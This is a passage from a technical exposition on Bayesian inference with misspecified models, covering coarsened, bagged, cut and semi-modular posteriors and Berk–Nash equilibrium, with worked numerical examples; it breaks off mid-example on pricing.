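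Acting on that willingness without calibration would be expensive. Someone who relied on the income posterior with η = 1 would offer odds of 19 to 1 on intervals that miss the median three times out of four. The coherence requirement doesn't prevent this, so the case for treating the posterior as a belief depends heavily on how the user chose η. On the other hand, McAlinn and Takanashi's test doesn't require anyone to believe the likelihood. The absolute-loss posterior passes although nobody thinks incomes follow a Laplace distribution, and so does the ordinary posterior of any model known to be false. Nott and colleagues are stricter. They doubt that a conventional analysis of a seriously misspecified model usually means anything, and look for cases where a related model that the analyst trusts can give it a meaning.

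McAlinn and Takanashi's own interpretation has a drawback too. An agent that simply maximises expected utility has no reason to choose at random, since it can do at least as well by always taking the best action. A spread-out decision posterior is optimal only for an agent that also values staying close to the default.

### Scoring the averaged forecast

All the updates so far score each hypothesis separately and then average the losses. Jewson's review cites recent work that modifies the optimisation problem to target predictions: *Predictive variational inference* by Lai and Yao (2024), *Prediction-centric uncertainty quantification via MMD* by Shen and colleagues (2025) and *Predictively oriented posteriors* by McLatchie and colleagues (2025). A simple version averages the hypotheses' forecasts first, then scores the average, and keeps the KL penalty.

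Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.55 and the learner allows only 0.4 and 0.6. With enough tosses, an ordinary posterior puts all its weight on 0.6 and forecasts heads with probability 0.6. If the learner scores the averaged forecast instead, the weights settle at 75% on 0.6 and 25% on 0.4, and the forecast is 0.55, the true probability.

This is the opposite of SafeBayes, which scores hypotheses separately to avoid rewarding bad hypotheses for a good average. It also gives up the coherence requirement, because the loss is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each hypothesis. The 75% is a mixing weight, not the probability that 0.6 is the closest model, since by then it is certain that 0.6 is the closest. The weight is useful for forecasting the tosses but not for learning which hypothesis is closer to the truth.

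## Coarsened and bagged posteriors

A user who can't say which part of a model is wrong may still have a rough idea of how wrong it is. Miller and Dunson (2015) show how to use this in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*. They assume that the model would correctly describe an ideal dataset and that the real data are a slightly distorted copy of it. For example, a laboratory may have run a few experiments under different conditions or recorded some results incorrectly.

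The ordinary posterior conditions on the model having generated exactly the observed data, which the user knows to be false. The coarsened posterior conditions on the weaker event that the model generated a dataset close to the observed one, meaning that the KL divergence between the frequencies in the two datasets is below some limit R. Users rarely know R, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential prior with rate α. R then has mean 1/α, so a larger α means a smaller expected distortion.

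### Why coarsening is a form of tempering

The coarsened posterior looks hard to compute, since it involves every dataset that the model could have generated. For the KL divergence, however, it is roughly a tempered posterior. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. If an ideal dataset has divergence d from the real one, R exceeds d with probability e^(−αd). Each possible ideal dataset therefore counts with that weight.
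2. The support for θ is the average of these weights over all the datasets of size n that θ could generate.
3. If n is very large, the frequencies in a dataset from θ almost equal the probabilities under θ. The average is then about exp(−α × KL(data ‖ p_θ)). This divergence is minus the average log-likelihood per observation, plus a term that is the same for every θ. The support for θ is therefore proportional to p(data | θ)^(α/n).
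4. If n is smaller, the frequencies also vary by chance. Near the peak, the chance variation and the weights both look like bell curves, with variances proportional to 1/n and 1/α. Averaging one over the other adds the variances, which replaces α in the exponent with 1/(1/n + 1/α), or αn/(α + n).

Dividing by n gives the power:

p(θ | coarsened data) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)^(α/(α + n)), approximately

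Miller and Dunson justify the fourth step for data with finitely many possible outcomes and extend it to other data by analogy. In their example with coin-like data, the approximate and exact answers were indistinguishable on a graph.

With a power of α/(α + n), n observations count as much as αn/(α + n) ordinary ones. This effective sample size is always smaller than α. For α = 100, it grows as follows:

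| Observations | Power | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 99.99 |

With a small dataset, the coarsened posterior is therefore almost the same as the ordinary one, but it eventually stops narrowing as the dataset grows. Miller and Dunson consider this appropriate because more data with the same distortion cannot remove the doubt about that distortion.

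Coarsening helps prevent overconfidence when a fair coin is tossed and the learner considers only two equally wrong hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. With even prior odds and 10,000 tosses, coarsening with α = 100 reduces the standard deviation of the posterior log odds from about 40 to about 0.4. The posterior probability of the 0.6 hypothesis then lies between 40% and 60% in about two thirds of datasets. Unwarranted confidence in one hypothesis is most likely at 100 tosses, but even then the learner is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis in only about 2% of datasets.

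Coarsening also limits confidence when one hypothesis is better. If the learner allows 0.3 and 0.6, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 level off at about 800 to 1.

### Choosing α

Since the expected divergence is 1/α, a user can set α by guessing the size of the distortion. For a coin whose ideal chance of heads is one half, a distortion that moves the share of heads by ε produces a divergence of about 2ε², which gives α = 1/(2ε²). In a regression with noise of standard deviation σ, an error of about δ in the predicted average gives α = 2σ²/δ².

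Miller and Dunson test whether the success rate of an experiment is exactly one half, against an alternative that spreads its prior evenly between 0 and 1. They allow for a distortion of about 0.02, so α is 1,250. After 100,000 trials, their formulas give these probabilities for a rate of one half:

| Observed successes | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0000005 | 96% |
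| 56% | practically 0 | 0.4% |

The coarsened posterior accounts for a discrepancy within the tolerance but not one three times as large. In the first row, the closest model θ* has a rate of 0.51, while the ideal rate is 0.5. A coarsened posterior describes uncertainty about the ideal value, so its intervals are far too wide for estimating θ*.

α can also be thought of as a sample size at which the model's faults would still be hard to see. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed groups and fitted mixtures of bell curves. A histogram of 100 points shows the two groups but not their skew, so Miller and Dunson set α to 100. As the sample grew to 10,000, the ordinary posterior kept adding bell curves to match the skewed shapes, while the coarsened posterior continued to favour two.

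Miller and Dunson's main application to real data predicts the birthweight of 2,379 infants from 71 candidate variables. The ordinary posterior typically used about ten variables. With α = 100, which allows for errors of about 45 grams, the coarsened posterior typically used only the baby's body length. With α = 500, or about 20 grams, it added the mother's weight at delivery and, with less certainty, the length of the pregnancy. Miller and Dunson think the model is probably wrong by at least 10 grams, so they doubt some of the extra variables in the ordinary posterior. Nobody knows the correct list of variables, so the application shows how the conclusions depend on the tolerance but can't show which tolerance is right.

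A simulated regression with a known answer gives stronger evidence. The true relationship was slightly curved, but the model was linear, with several correlated variables. With 10,000 observations, the ordinary 95% intervals for three of the six coefficients were far from the true values, while the coarsened intervals contained all six true values. But Miller and Dunson chose α using their knowledge of the truth, and at least one coarsened interval was much wider than necessary.

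The method has no way to estimate α from the data. A rough guess may be enough, since in a time-series experiment with 10,000 observations, any α from 100 to 1,200 gave most of the probability to the right model. Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, choose the power by simulation instead. They study the patterns of mutation that causes such as smoking or ultraviolet light leave in tumours, and want to know how many patterns a set of tumours contains. Their procedure has three steps:

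1. Fit known patterns to the real data, and use the fit to simulate new datasets. One follows the model exactly. The others have 2% contamination, patterns that differ slightly between patients, or twice the expected variance.
2. Analyse each simulated dataset with a range of powers.
3. Choose the largest power that recovers the known patterns accurately without adding false ones.

Xue and colleagues report that their method recovers more true patterns than leading methods, both in simulations and in genomes from six types of cancer. The simulations favour their method somewhat, because the researchers generated the test data with the same four processes that they used to choose the power.

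### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

Bagging does not require a guess about the size of the error. It uses the data to estimate how much the posterior would vary from one dataset to another, and adds that variation to the posterior's own uncertainty. The procedure for n observations is:

1. Draw M observations at random from the data, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
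2. Compute the ordinary posterior from this resample.
3. Repeat these two steps 50 to 100 times.
4. Average the posteriors.

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees tried this in 2002 and 2003, and the statistician Peter Bühlmann later named it BayesBag. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, work out its large-sample behaviour. The variance of an average of distributions is their average variance plus the variance of their centres. With full-size resamples (M = n) and one parameter, this comes to

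1/(nV) + D/(nV²)

The first term is the ordinary posterior variance and the second is the sandwich variance. The bagged posterior is therefore never narrower than the sandwich covariance requires. In the normal model with an assumed variance of 1, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval for the mean changes as follows:

| True variance | Ordinary posterior | Bagged posterior, M = n |
|---|---|---|
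| 1 (model correct) | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 67% | 97% |
| 25 | 30% | 95% |

The bagged interval comes closer to the right width as the overconfidence gets worse. Bagging also adjusts each parameter separately, which a single learning rate cannot do. In the earlier example of temperature and pressure gauges, where only the temperature variance is wrong, the bagged intervals cover the true value about 97% of the time for temperature and 99% for pressure.

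The theorem assumes that the posteriors from the resamples concentrate around θ* at the usual rate, so it gives no guarantee in cases like the regression with half the points at zero.

### What bagging achieves in practice

Huggins and Miller judge posteriors by whether they are reproducible. If two people collect separate datasets from the same source and each computes a valid 95% interval, the intervals must overlap with probability at least 0.95², or about 90%. This holds whatever fixed quantity the intervals are meant to cover, so nobody has to decide what the "true" parameter of a wrong model is. In the normal model with a true variance of 25, ordinary intervals overlap only about 42% of the time, while bagged ones overlap more than 99% of the time. Passing this test is necessary for intervals to be valid but not sufficient, since reporting the same interval for every dataset would also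 pass.

They applied the test to a model that predicts violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 100 variables. The ordinary posterior failed in most of 50 random splits of the data, while the bagged posterior passed in all 50. The bagged forecasts also had a better average log score on held-out communities, 4.3 compared with 5.4. Besides widening the intervals, bagging changed some conclusions. For example, the ordinary posterior for the effect of high rents lay below zero, but the bagged one had a sharp peak at zero.

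In simulated regressions, the ordinary posterior's log score was at most about 0.2 higher than the bagged posterior's when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, the bagged posterior's score was higher by between 0.2 and almost 10. In an earlier paper, *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2019) tried bagging on four cancer datasets that showed little sign of misspecification, and the average log scores differed by a negligible amount, less than 0.02.

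Huggins and Miller justify the averaging with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating beliefs after learning a distribution instead of a fact. Under this rule, someone who knew the true distribution of possible datasets, but had not seen a particular one, would average the posterior over that distribution. Resampling approximates this average. A strict Bayesian could object that the user has seen a particular dataset and should condition on it. Coarsening avoids this objection because it is ordinary conditioning on weaker information.

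### The mismatch index

The extra width of a full-size bagged posterior is also a measure of misspecification. Write v for the variance of the ordinary posterior and v* for that of the bagged one. If the model is correct, the two terms in the bagged variance are equal and v* should be about 2v. Huggins and Miller define the mismatch index, in its large-sample version, as

1 − 2v/v*

An index near 0 gives no sign of a problem. A positive value means the ordinary posterior is overconfident, and a negative value means it is underconfident. In the normal model, the index is 0.6 for a true variance of 4 and 0.92 for a true variance of 25. The index is undefined if v* is smaller than v, which can happen when the misfit is severe, the posterior has several peaks or the sample is too small.

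The same two variances show how to remove the unnecessary width. The bagged variance is proportional to 1/M, and it matches the sandwich variance when

M = n × v*/(v* − v)

This is 2n for a correct model and 1.25n for the normal model with a true variance of 4. Huggins and Miller recommend M = n when the variances are hard to estimate, because the resulting interval may be too wide but not too narrow.

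The index measures whether the posterior has the right width, not whether the model fits, so it can miss faults that a predictive check finds. When the food inspector's data are ten negatives followed by ten positives, resampling mixes up the order, and the index is about −0.05, which gives no warning. A badly chosen prior can also make the index positive or undefined even when the likelihood is correct.

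### Choosing between models

For model selection, the user averages the models' posterior probabilities over the resamples. Huggins and Miller prove that if two wrong models fit equally well, and each resample is as large as the original dataset, the bagged probability of either model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It is less extreme than the ordinary posterior probability, but it still varies by chance from one dataset to another.

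Smaller resamples reduce the role of luck. If M is a tenth of n, a lucky lead in the original data shrinks to a tenth of its size in the average resample. The random variation between resamples shrinks only to about a third, so it swamps the lead, and each model wins about half of the resamples. The theorem shows that the bagged probability converges to one half if M grows more slowly than n but faster than √n. For the tied coins after 10,000 tosses, the methods compare as follows:

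| Method | Probability of 0.6 in the middle two thirds of datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | usually near 0 or near 1 |
| Bagged, M = 10,000 | 16% to 84% |
| Bagged, M = 6,310 (n^0.95) | 21% to 79% |
| Bagged, M = 1,000 (n^0.75) | 38% to 62% |
| Coarsened, α = 100 | 40% to 60% |

The drawback of bagging is that it takes more data to identify a model that really is better. In the comparison of 0.3 with 0.6, the ordinary posterior puts practically all its probability on 0.6 after 1,000 tosses. With M = n^0.75, or 178, the bagged posterior typically puts about 92% there.

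Huggins and Miller therefore use n^0.95 by default. They recommend n^0.75 only if the mismatch index is at least 0.3 and the dataset is large compared with the number of parameters. To compute the index, they use a model that contains all the others, such as a regression that includes every variable.

They tested this on a simulated regression with ten correlated variables, in which the outcome depended on the cube of the fifth. The model allowed at most two variables and only straight-line effects. The two best-fitting pairs were the second and third variables and the seventh and eighth, neither of which includes the real cause. In large samples, the ordinary posterior became certain of one pair or the other, depending on the dataset. Bagging with M = n^0.75 converged more slowly on the closest model, which was an advantage here because the results were much more stable and gave more weight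 to the fourth, fifth and sixth variables.

Huggins and Miller also tested bagging on the problem of contradictory evolutionary trees, using genetic data from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus and five models of how genes change. For each model, they took the set of trees that together had 99% of the posterior probability, then measured how much probability the sets for different models shared. Under ordinary Bayes, the simplest model shared at most 0.2% with any other. With bagging, every pair of models shared some trees, and these typically had 30% to 50% of the probability.

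The bagged posteriors of all but one model still gave substantial probability to the two trees that the most flexible DNA model favoured under ordinary Bayes. So bagging did not produce this overlap simply by spreading the probability over a huge number of trees, which would have made the overlap worthless. This is good evidence that bagging reduces contradictions, but not that the trees are correct.

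### Comparing the two methods

The methods differ most when the model is correct. Coarsening then discards information permanently, whereas bagging with full-size resamples only doubles the variance:

| | Coarsened posterior | Bagged posterior |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must supply | the expected size of the model's error, as α | the resample size M, which has usable defaults |
| Computation | one posterior | 50 to 100 posteriors |
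| Standard deviation for a mean after 10,000 measurements, if the assumed variance of 1 is correct | 0.10 with α = 100 | 0.014 with M = n |
| Odds for a clearly better model as data accumulate | level off | keep growing |

For comparison, the ordinary posterior in the third row has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is correct.

The computation for bagging is manageable with many processors, because each resample is a separate job. Smaller resamples may require more of them. With resamples of size M = 1,000 from n = 10,000 observations, it takes about 122 resamples to be 95% sure of using every observation at least once. Coarsening can be faster than ordinary Bayes, since a flatter posterior is often easier to explore, but some standard algorithms for mixtures no longer work. For time series, Miller and Dunson use the same power without a full justification. Bagging a time series needs a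 resampling scheme that preserves the dependence, and Huggins and Miller have proved their results only for independent data.

Both methods reduce confidence, but neither adds the missing hypothesis. In the dose example, setting α to match the misfit on the old records gives a value of about 90. The true benefit of dose 10 is −10, but after a million patients the coarsened 95% interval for it runs from about 7.4 to 8.7, and the bagged one from about 8.02 to 8.04.

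Bagging can leave the ordinary posterior unchanged. When all five of the inspector's dishes test positive, every resample also consists of five positives, so the bagged probability of a careless kitchen is still 0.9999997. Coarsening with α = 5 lowers it to 0.9994. Both methods leave the probability of contaminated strips at zero.

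## Cutting off a suspect part of the model

Coarsening and bagging don't require the user to know which part of the model is wrong, but sometimes the user does know. The food inspector, for example, may trust her first packet of strips, which gave ten negatives, and doubt the second, which gave ten positives. If she treats all the strips alike, her estimate of the infection rate is 50%, but with the first packet alone it is about 8%. She could throw away the second packet's results, but in many problems the suspect data are the only source of information about something else the user wants to know. Modular methods keep these data in the analysis but limit what the learner can conclude from them.

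### Modules and feedback

Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, describes a model with two parts, or modules. The first has data Z, which depend on a parameter φ. The second has data Y, which depend on both φ and a further parameter θ. The user trusts the first module and doubts the second. The ordinary posterior, called the full posterior in this context, is

p(φ, θ | Z, Y) = p(φ | Z, Y) × p(θ | Y, φ)

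By Bayes' rule, the first factor is

p(φ | Z, Y) ∝ p(φ | Z) × p(Y | φ)

where p(Y | φ) = ∫ p(Y | φ, θ) p(θ | φ) dθ. This integral is the likelihood of the suspect data at a given φ, averaged over θ. It is called the feedback term, because through it the second module changes the estimate of φ. The cut posterior drops it:

p_cut(φ, θ | Z, Y) = p(φ | Z) × p(θ | Y, φ)

The learner now estimates φ from Z alone, and then estimates θ from Y for each plausible value of φ. This carries the uncertainty about φ over to θ, which plugging in a single best estimate of φ would not do. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) proves that the cut posterior is the closest distribution to the original model, in KL divergence, among those without feedback from Y to φ. The paper also extends the method to more than two modules by splitting the model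 repeatedly.

A simulation from a talk by Plummer (2015), *Feedback in Bayesian Models*, shows how feedback does harm. Researchers often have only a rough measurement of each person's exposure to a risk, plus a small validation study that compares it with the true exposure. In the simulation, the outcome jumped at a threshold of exposure, but the model assumed a straight line. Using the outcome data along with the validation study made the rough measurement seem less accurate than the validation study showed, because extra measurement error could explain why the outcomes did not follow the line.

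### An example with biased data

In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) analyse an example by Liu, Bayarri and Berger in which the effect is easy to calculate. The true value of a quantity φ is 0. The user has 100 clean readings with mean φ and variance 1, and 1,000 further readings with mean φ + θ and the same variance. The true shift θ is 1, but the user expects it to be small and gives it a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.1.

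Suppose that the clean readings average 0, the others average 1, and the prior for φ is flat. After averaging over the shift, the second average has a variance of 0.1² + 1/1,000 = 0.011 as a measurement of φ, compared with 0.01 for the clean average. The learner therefore gives the two averages almost equal weight:

| | Truth | Full posterior, mean and 95% interval | Cut posterior, mean and 95% interval |
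|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 0 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) | 0 (−0.20 to 0.20) |
| θ | 1 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) | 0.91 (0.72 to 1.10) |

The full posterior is concentrated away from both true values, while the cut posterior's intervals contain them. Collecting more of the shifted readings would not help, because the full posterior for φ would be centred at 0.5 even with an unlimited number of them. More clean readings would eventually correct it. Carmona and Nicholls (2020) point out in *Semi-Modular Inference* that the model class contains the truth here and the fault is a badly chosen prior.

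Jacob and colleagues simulated such data and compared forecasts of the clean readings by total log score, where lower is better. A learner that used only the clean readings, updating after each one, scored 144.5. A learner that had first updated on the 1,000 shifted readings scored 165.0, worse than the 151.4 of a learner that never updated its prior. The full posterior predicted the shifted readings better, scoring 1,423 against 1,443 for the cut posterior. Jacob and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the distribution for φ by how well it predicts the trusted data, and keeping it even if the suspect data become harder to predict.

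### Papillomavirus and cervical cancer

Plummer applies the cut posterior to a simplified version of a real study of human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Surveys in 13 countries counted the women infected with high-risk types of the virus, and cancer registries counted the cases of cervical cancer in the same populations. The first module estimates the share φᵢ of women infected in country i. The second assumes that

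log (cancer rate in country i) = θ₁ + θ₂φᵢ

The second module is doubtful because smoking, childbirth and hormonal contraceptives also affect cancer risk, so countries with the same infection rate can have different cancer rates. In the full posterior, the estimated infection rates can shift to improve the fit. In Plummer's analysis, the full and cut posteriors for the slope θ₂ hardly overlap.

Jacob and colleagues found that the cut posterior predicted the survey data better than the full posterior, by 10 points of total log score, but predicted the cancer data worse, by 109 points. Nobody knows the true value of θ₂, the slope between infection and cancer, so these scores cannot show which estimate of it is right. The argument for the cut posterior is that the slope is hard to interpret if the infection rates used to estimate it have been adjusted to fit the line.

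A more recent application, *Bayesian palaeoclimate reconstruction from zero-inflated count-compositional pollen data* (2026), infers past climate from fossil pollen. It first estimates how pollen depends on climate, and does not let the fossil counts change that estimate.

### Why simple sampling algorithms go wrong

To sample the cut posterior, the user can draw φ from p(φ | Z), draw θ from p(θ | Y, φ), and repeat. This works if each draw of θ is independent of the previous one. In most models, however, the user has to rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces each new θ by taking a random step from the last one. The ordinary version takes account of the current θ when it updates φ, but the "cut" function in the software package OpenBUGS ignores both θ and Y. φ can then jump a long way, and a single step may not bring θ to a suitable value for the new φ.

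In the biased-data example, suppose that each update moves θ only a tenth of the way towards its average for the current φ, and adds enough random noise that θ would have the right distribution if φ never changed. If φ is redrawn at every update, θ lags behind and its standard deviation is 0.037 instead of the correct 0.096. The resulting 95% interval, 0.84 to 0.98, excludes the true shift.

Plummer ran the HPV model in OpenBUGS with three kinds of step. For each kind, two separate chains agreed, which is the usual sign of success, but the three kinds converged to three different distributions. A standard correction, which accepts or rejects each step with a suitable probability, would require p(Y | φ), an integral that can rarely be calculated exactly.

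A reliable alternative is to draw many values of φ, run a separate chain for θ at each one, and pool the results, but this takes a lot of computation. Plummer also suggests moving φ to its new value in small stages and updating θ at each stage. In the HPV example, the results stopped changing noticeably somewhere between 64 and 128 stages, but the method is only approximate. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, derive normal approximations that can replace the separate chains in large samples. *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data* (2025) offers a method for users without the first module's data.

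### What cutting costs

If the suspect module is sound, cutting it off wastes information. In the biased-data example, the full posterior for φ has a standard deviation of 0.072, compared with 0.1 for the cut posterior. A user who cuts would need about 191 clean readings instead of 100 to get the same precision. Whether this is worth paying depends on the size of the true shift:

| True shift | Typical error in φ, full posterior | Typical error in φ, cut posterior |
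|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The typical error is the root mean square error of the posterior mean over repeated datasets. The full posterior is more accurate when the shift is below about 0.18, even though its model is slightly wrong. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that some information from the suspect module is most useful when the trusted module has little data.

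Cutting can also bias the estimate of θ towards zero. Carmona and Nicholls reanalyse a study of whether larger settlements in early Mesopotamia manured their fields less. The manure level is missing for about half of the observations, so the learner infers it, mainly from the nitrogen in ancient grain. The suspect module relates manure level to settlement size. If the learner ignores this relationship when it fills in the missing levels, the filled-in values partly hide any real effect of size. The odds that larger settlements used less manure were only 5.5 to 1 under the cut posterior.

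### Letting in part of the feedback

Semi-modular inference, which Carmona and Nicholls introduced, is a compromise between the full and cut posteriors. It has two stages:

1. Estimate φ from both modules, but raise the likelihood of the suspect module to a power η between 0 and 1. This stage also produces an estimate of θ, which the user discards.
2. For each plausible φ, estimate θ again from Y, using the likelihood at full strength.

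With η = 1 the result is the full posterior, and with η = 0 it is the cut posterior. Unlike ordinary tempering, the method leaves the trusted data at full strength. In the biased-data example, the posterior for φ changes with η as follows:

| η | Mean of φ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.096 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

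Halving η makes little difference here, because 500 shifted readings are still plenty and the prior on the shift limits their influence. A user who chose η = 0.5 as a cautious compromise would get almost the full posterior.

Carmona and Nicholls choose the η whose averaged forecasts have the best expected log score on new data. They tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 25 unbiased readings and 50 biased but less noisy ones. The best η was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of the datasets. Semi-modular inference estimated φ more accurately than the cut posterior in 46% of the datasets and less accurately in only 0.2%. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers knew the true process, whereas a real user has to estimate the score. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) extends the approach to models that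 describe each variable separately and then link them.

### When partial feedback lowers risk

Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, use a different compromise, which mixes the two posteriors for φ directly:

(1 − ω) × cut posterior + ω × full posterior

For a single parameter, they set the weight ω to

(variance of cut − variance of full) / (difference between their means)²

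with a maximum of 1, and to zero if the cut posterior has the smaller variance. If the two means are close, bias is probably not a serious problem, and the rule favours the more precise full posterior. If they are far apart, it favours the cut posterior. On typical data from the biased-data example, ω is 1 for a true shift of 0.1 and 0.02 for a true shift of 1.

Frazier and Nott compare the methods by risk, the expected loss of parameter values drawn from the posterior. Their main theorem covers cases in which the error in the suspect module shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so that even with a large sample it is unclear which posterior is better. In these cases, a general version of their rule has a large-sample risk no higher than the cut posterior's, whatever the direction of the error. Its risk is also no higher than the full posterior's if the squared bias added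 by using the full posterior is at least as large as the variance added by cutting.

The theorem requires the total extra variance from cutting to be more than twice the largest amount in any one direction. This is possible only with at least three shared parameters, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the biased-data example. When the suspect module is badly wrong, the mixture converges to the cut posterior.

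The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the rule also did well in a simulation that judged it on a single parameter. There were 100 groups of J observations each, and the model assumed that the group averages followed a bell curve. The first group was an outlier, and the task was to estimate the spread within it. The outlier became less extreme as J increased. The table gives the risk, multiplied by 100:

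| Observations per group | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,679 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The mixture avoided the full posterior's very large error in the first row and had the lowest risk in the others. But under the theorem's assumptions, if the suspect module causes any bias, only the cut posterior's intervals for φ have the right coverage. Frazier and Nott acknowledge that the mixture's intervals do not have the right coverage when ω is above zero.

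The choice of criterion can also change the conclusion. In the Mesopotamian study, Carmona and Nicholls's predictive score selected η = 0.82, which raised the odds that larger settlements used less manure from 5.5:1 to 117:1. For the effect of settlement size, Frazier and Nott's rule selected the cut posterior. For other parameters in the same model, it put weights of 0.2 to 1 on the full posterior.

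### The trusted module must be sound

All these methods depend on the user trusting the right module. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) states that, in models combining several groups of data and under the usual technical conditions, the learner finds the true parameters of the trusted groups however wrong the suspect groups are, but only if the likelihoods of the trusted groups are correct. Nott and colleagues also rely on a correctly specified module for modular methods to be meaningful.

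Suppose that in the biased-data example the shift is in the 100 trusted readings rather than in the suspect ones. The cut posterior for φ is then centred at 1, ten standard deviations from the truth. The full posterior is centred at 0.52, so cutting roughly doubles the error.

A predictive check would show that something is wrong, since the two averages differ by nearly seven times the standard deviation the model allows for. But it would give the same result whichever set had the shift, so the user needs outside evidence, such as a calibration record for one of the instruments. The inspector has the same problem with her two packets of strips. If the new strips work and the kitchen has started on an infected delivery of chicken, cutting off the new strips' results leaves her estimate of the infection rate at 8%, even though all the last ten dishes were infected.

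## When the agent's own actions produce its data

In most of the examples so far, the learner's behaviour had no effect on the data, so the closest model θ* was fixed. When an agent acts on its posterior, its actions affect which data it sees next and perhaps which model is closest, so predicting its beliefs also requires predicting its behaviour.

### A clinic that learns from its own trials

The clinic in the dose example fitted a straight line to records of doses between 0 and 1, and so chose dose 10. The true benefit of dose x is x − 0.2x². Suppose the clinic now refits the line after each patient and gives the next patient the dose with the highest predicted benefit. It starts with a flat prior over straight lines and 100 noise-free records of past doses, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

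The first patient receives dose 10 and has a benefit of −10. This single result changes the fitted slope from 0.8 to −0.94. A falling line is highest at its left end, so the next patient receives dose 0, and so does every patient after that:

| Patients given dose 0 so far | Fitted line | Predicted benefit of dose 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 − 0.94x | −1.45 |
| 100 | 0.38 − 0.71x | −1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 − 0.56x | −1.35 |
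| Limit | −0.54x | −1.34 |

The true benefit of dose 2.5 is 1.25. The agent never finds this out, because the results at dose 0 correct the line's height there but never make its slope positive. Nothing seems wrong to the agent, because in the long run it predicts a benefit of 0 from dose 0 and gets 0.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of such resting points. For a single agent, it has three steps:

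1. Describe the agent's behaviour by σ(x), the share of the time it takes each action x. Together with the true process, this determines what data arrive.
2. Find the hypotheses that best fit those data. If q(· | x) is the true distribution of outcomes after action x, and p_θ(· | x) is the distribution under hypothesis θ, these are the hypotheses with the smallest value of Σ σ(x) × KL(q(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)).
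3. Look for a belief that puts all its probability on these hypotheses and makes every action the agent takes optimal. If there is one, the behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

The name "Berk-Nash equilibrium" combines Berk, who studied where misspecified posteriors settle, with the Nash equilibrium of game theory. Both equilibria require optimal behaviour, but a Nash equilibrium also requires correct beliefs.

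Always choosing dose 0 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because only the divergence at dose 0 then counts, and every line through the origin fits perfectly there. One such line is −0.54x, under which dose 0 is the best choice.

The definition's only limit on beliefs about untried actions is that they must come from the model class. In the dose example, any other fixed dose is also an equilibrium, because a horizontal line through its true benefit fits perfectly and makes all doses look equally good. Most of these equilibria are fragile, since even a slight tilt in the line would send the agent to dose 0 or dose 10. The agent's prior and early data determine where it ends up.

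Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite, although the agent may have to mix several actions. They also prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports that the stable outcomes of many other misspecified learning processes are also Berk–Nash equilibria, or a subset of them.

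A wrong model does not always lead to a bad equilibrium. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax but believes that the tax on an extra dollar is the same at every income. If she fits a straight line to her own tax bills, and her income follows a bell curve, the slope equals the average tax on an extra dollar at her current effort. That is all she needs to know, so she works the right amount. If she instead assumes that the tax on an extra dollar equals her average tax rate, she works too much. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) shows that people with a wrong model can earn more than people with the right one when they play against others, because their beliefs can commit them to an advantageous strategy.

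### Behaviour that never settles

The clinic's agent gets stuck, but other misspecified learners keep changing their behaviour for ever. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gave an early example. Esponda and Pouzo analyse a more general version, in which a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller assumes that sales equal a − b × price plus noise, and considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. The true values would be 42 and 4, which are outside these ranges.

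| Price charged so far | Best-fitting demand | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | for example, 35 − 3.3 × price | 57 | 20 |
| Always 2 | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |

Several lines fit equally well in the first row, but the low price is better under all of them. A seller who charges either price for long enough will therefore try the other.

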